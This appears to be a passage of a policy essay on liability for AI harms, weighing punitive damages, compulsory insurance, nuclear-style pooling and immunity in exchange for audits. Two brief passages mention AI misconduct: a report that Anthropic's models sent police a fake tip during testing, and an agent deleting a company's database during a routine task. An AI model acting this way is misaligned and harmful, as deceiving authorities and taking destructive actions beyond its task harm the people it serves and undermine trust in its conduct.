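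Courts would have to change the law, too. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has said that an award more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the clinical trial, the award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and that some precedents support high multiples.

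Estimating the risk is harder still. If the jury in the clinical trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, and the evidence might not favour either figure. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but an excessive award is harder to correct than a mistaken rule, because paying it may have bankrupted the company.

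The results are odd when judged by parity. Volunteers knowingly deceived by a human recruiter might have received punitive damages under existing law, so dropping the requirement of malice restores some equality. But an award of $20 million for a $100,000 injury is far more than equality requires, and the people who suffer the eventual catastrophe still receive 5% of their losses. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages for public purposes. A state could put most of the $20 million into a fund for victims of later AI disasters, which would leave the company's incentive unchanged and give the money to people who would otherwise go unpaid.

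### Insurance for frontier developers

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that could find neither an affordable policy nor investors willing to put up the capital could not release its model. An insurer would study the risks before release, while the developer can still fix them, and might be more cautious than a company racing its competitors.

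Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't have this effect unless the developer is liable. A company that owes nothing for its agents' mistakes has little to insure against. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for risks that insurers can't cover. It would ease the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

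Insurance is not yet set up to cover such harm. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) find in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for losses caused by an agent's mistakes, so users bear them. Users' own policies may not help, because cyber and software insurance mainly covers security breaches, outages and professional errors. An agent deleting a company's database during a routine task doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

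Insurers also lack records of past claims, and the same model can be harmless in one company and ruinous in another. Xu and colleagues therefore propose pricing each job separately, based on the agent's log of actions and what the customer stands to lose. In a test on simulated customers, charging everyone the same price for the same AI product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, and their method reduced the error to $569. With a single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

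These results come from a simulation in which the researchers' own rules determined the losses, so real claims could look quite different. Xu and colleagues' more durable conclusion is that a general-purpose agent isn't insurable by itself. An insurer can set a price only for an agent in a defined role, with limited permissions and a history of similar jobs. That might include an agent that pays invoices, but not a frontier model that millions of people use for anything they like.

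Shared failures are the greater obstacle to insuring catastrophes. Let *q* be the chance that a flaw in a widely used model hits every customer in a given year, *s* the expected claim per customer in such a year, and *i* the expected claim per customer in a normal year. As the insurer takes on more customers, the variance of its average claim approaches *q*(1 − *q*)(*s* − *i*)², whereas it would approach zero if accidents were independent.

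Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who each expect to claim $10,000 in a normal year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that costs each of them $1 million. The average claim is then $19,900 a year. If the insurer charges $20,000, it collects $200 million a year but owes $10 billion, or 50 years of premiums, when the flaw appears. Doubling the number of customers doesn't help, because it doubles both amounts. Xu and colleagues say that insurers would need limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or a public backstop.

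Compulsory insurance could therefore pay for the clinical trial, and perhaps for a disaster costing several billion dollars, but not for a million deaths, because the insurer would go bankrupt as well.

Another proposal, from Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming, is to collect the money in advance through bonded penalties. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) summarises it. Someone sets money aside before an agent acts and forfeits it if the agent does harm. The bonds are meant for agents whose operators are anonymous, out of reach or too poor to pay, and for harm that arises when many agents interact and none is clearly to blame. They could help the victims of small operators, but a bond large enough for a catastrophe would be as hard to obtain as the insurance.

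### The nuclear model

The United States has faced this problem before, with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each reactor must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the country's reactor operators pay into a pool, including those that had nothing to do with it. The policy and the pool together cap what the industry owes. Victims would depend on Congress for anything above the cap. After a serious accident, operators also give up the defence that they were not at fault, so victims can be paid sooner.

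In 2024 the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested that this might be a good model for AI. Suppose ten developers each bought a $1 billion policy and promised up to $5 billion more if any of them caused a disaster. The total available for one disaster would be $51 billion. If a developer worth only $3 billion caused $20 billion of harm, its victims would be paid in full, whereas unlimited liability would leave them with a claim against a bankrupt company. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the pool would cover about 5% of the harm.

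Weil opposes copying the Act because the cap puts the cost of the worst accidents on the public. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe, so Weil thinks developers must bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through insurers. Incentives matter less in the nuclear industry, where regulators know how to make a power plant safe. Weil thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

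The objection has less force here, however, because the purpose of the no-worse-off principle is compensation. For victims, the pool is the more valuable part of the Act, and the cap can hurt them. If a developer with $500 billion in assets caused $400 billion of harm, a cap of $51 billion would compensate victims for about 13% of their losses, even though the developer could have paid for all of them. A legislature could require the pool without the cap, so the responsible developer would still owe whatever the pool did not cover. Developers would have a reason to watch one another's safety practices, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. They would probably resist this arrangement, because the nuclear industry got a cap in exchange for paying into its pool.

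### Benefits that developers don't capture

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that AI companies receive only part of the benefit they create. Suppose a model would be worth $10 billion to society, mostly through medical discoveries that other people make with it. Its developer expects to earn $2 billion and expects the model to cause $3 billion of harm. Society would gain a net $7 billion, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion and so would not release the model. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence law, which lets courts weigh these wider benefits.

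Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, and that Congress already spends billions on these. A subsidy of just over $1 billion would make the model in the example worth releasing. Exempting companies from liability is a poor substitute, because it rewards a dangerous model as much as a useful one. Weil adds that developers can often reduce the risk instead of giving up the model. If $1 billion of extra safety work cut the expected harm to $500 million, the developer would still make a $500 million profit under strict liability.

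Weil's reply relies on a government that can identify the useful models and pay for them in time, which would be hard. But under Ramakrishnan's alternative, if the developer takes reasonable care and the model still does $3 billion of harm, the victims bear the loss while everybody else benefits from the medical discoveries. This is compatible with parity, because victims of careful humans also bear their own losses, but it is harder to accept when the harm is large and the company has profited from the risk.

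Open models are a special case because a company that gives a model away captures even less of its value. The model bill for catastrophic harm would keep the developer strictly liable for foreseeable disasters for five years after it releases an open model. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that must pay for harm a law firm causes with its model may prefer to sell legal services itself and control how the model is used.

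### The penalty for looking and telling

Ramakrishnan's other objection, that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, is stronger under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that studies a danger and then goes ahead has created evidence against itself, while one that never looked can say it didn't know. Under strict liability, the company must compensate victims whatever it knew, so an internal study adds less to what it owes. The study might still help victims prove that the model caused their losses.

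Punitive damages for near misses would bring the problem back and make it worse. Suppose the clinical trial's developer had commissioned a study that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. The participants' lawyers would base their $2 billion claim on that study. A developer that foresaw this might not commission the study.

Weil argues that strict liability also rewards companies for looking for new ways to prevent harm, since a developer that finds one will save money. Negligence law doesn't do this, because it only requires established precautions. The incentive is strong for ordinary failures, which a company expects to pay for many times, but weaker for rare catastrophes, because the research is a certain expense and the disaster probably won't happen.

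Ramakrishnan doubts that any change in liability rules can solve this, and concludes that governments or neutral experts must check whether developers are investigating their risks properly. The White House took a small step in October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, as Stanciuc reports. Such an instruction may bring known incidents into the open, but it doesn't make companies look for dangers they haven't found.

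### Immunity in return for audits

Some proposals would lower liability to encourage openness and faster innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball observes that many American innovations developed with little exposure to tort law, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and most software. Ball thinks unrestricted lawsuits could halt the software industry's growth. Ball also thinks the system serves victims poorly, likening it to a casino in which a lucky few receive large sums.

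Ball sketches two compromises. In the first, developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on damages. In the second, companies or a standards body could write best practices, and any developer that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the standards and rely on its insurance.

Ball's more adventurous proposal would have AI systems negotiate a contract for each customer. A florist would get generous terms, and a hospital stricter ones because its risks are greater. In return for joining, AI companies would get a shield against tort claims. The contracts could provide for third parties, but a stranger harmed by the hospital's AI agent would have had no part in the negotiation. The developer and the hospital would both save money by promising her little, so lawmakers would have to set a minimum. For parity,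 that minimum would be what she could have claimed if a hospital employee had harmed her.

Haykel describes a similar exchange, in which developers receive immunity if they submit to outside audits and disclose how they work. This answers the disclosure objection, because a company that can't be sued has less reason to hide what it finds. But if an audited developer's agent cheats the retired teacher out of her $40,000, she may have no claim against the developer. Immunity preserves parity only if something else pays her, such as a no-fault fund. Haykel calls for more work on combining the approaches.

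Weil objects that passing an audit may prove very little. In 2024 Anthropic proposed to California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil replied that best practice may not be good enough while AI safety is unsolved, and that liability that applies only after a catastrophe is useless against the worst risks, since nobody can sue after human extinction. A safe harbour has the same weakness, because a company that has met the standard gains nothing from doing better.

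Ball partly agrees about the worst risks. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He excludes catastrophes from the contract system and suggests technical standards instead or, once people understand the risks better, collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

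A narrower exchange would keep ordinary damages and waive only punitive damages for developers that submit to audits and publish what they learn. The teacher and the trial participants could still claim for their losses, and a study of catastrophic risk would no longer expose its author to a $2 billion award. Preventing the catastrophe would then depend largely on the auditors, who would need access to models before release and the power to delay a release.
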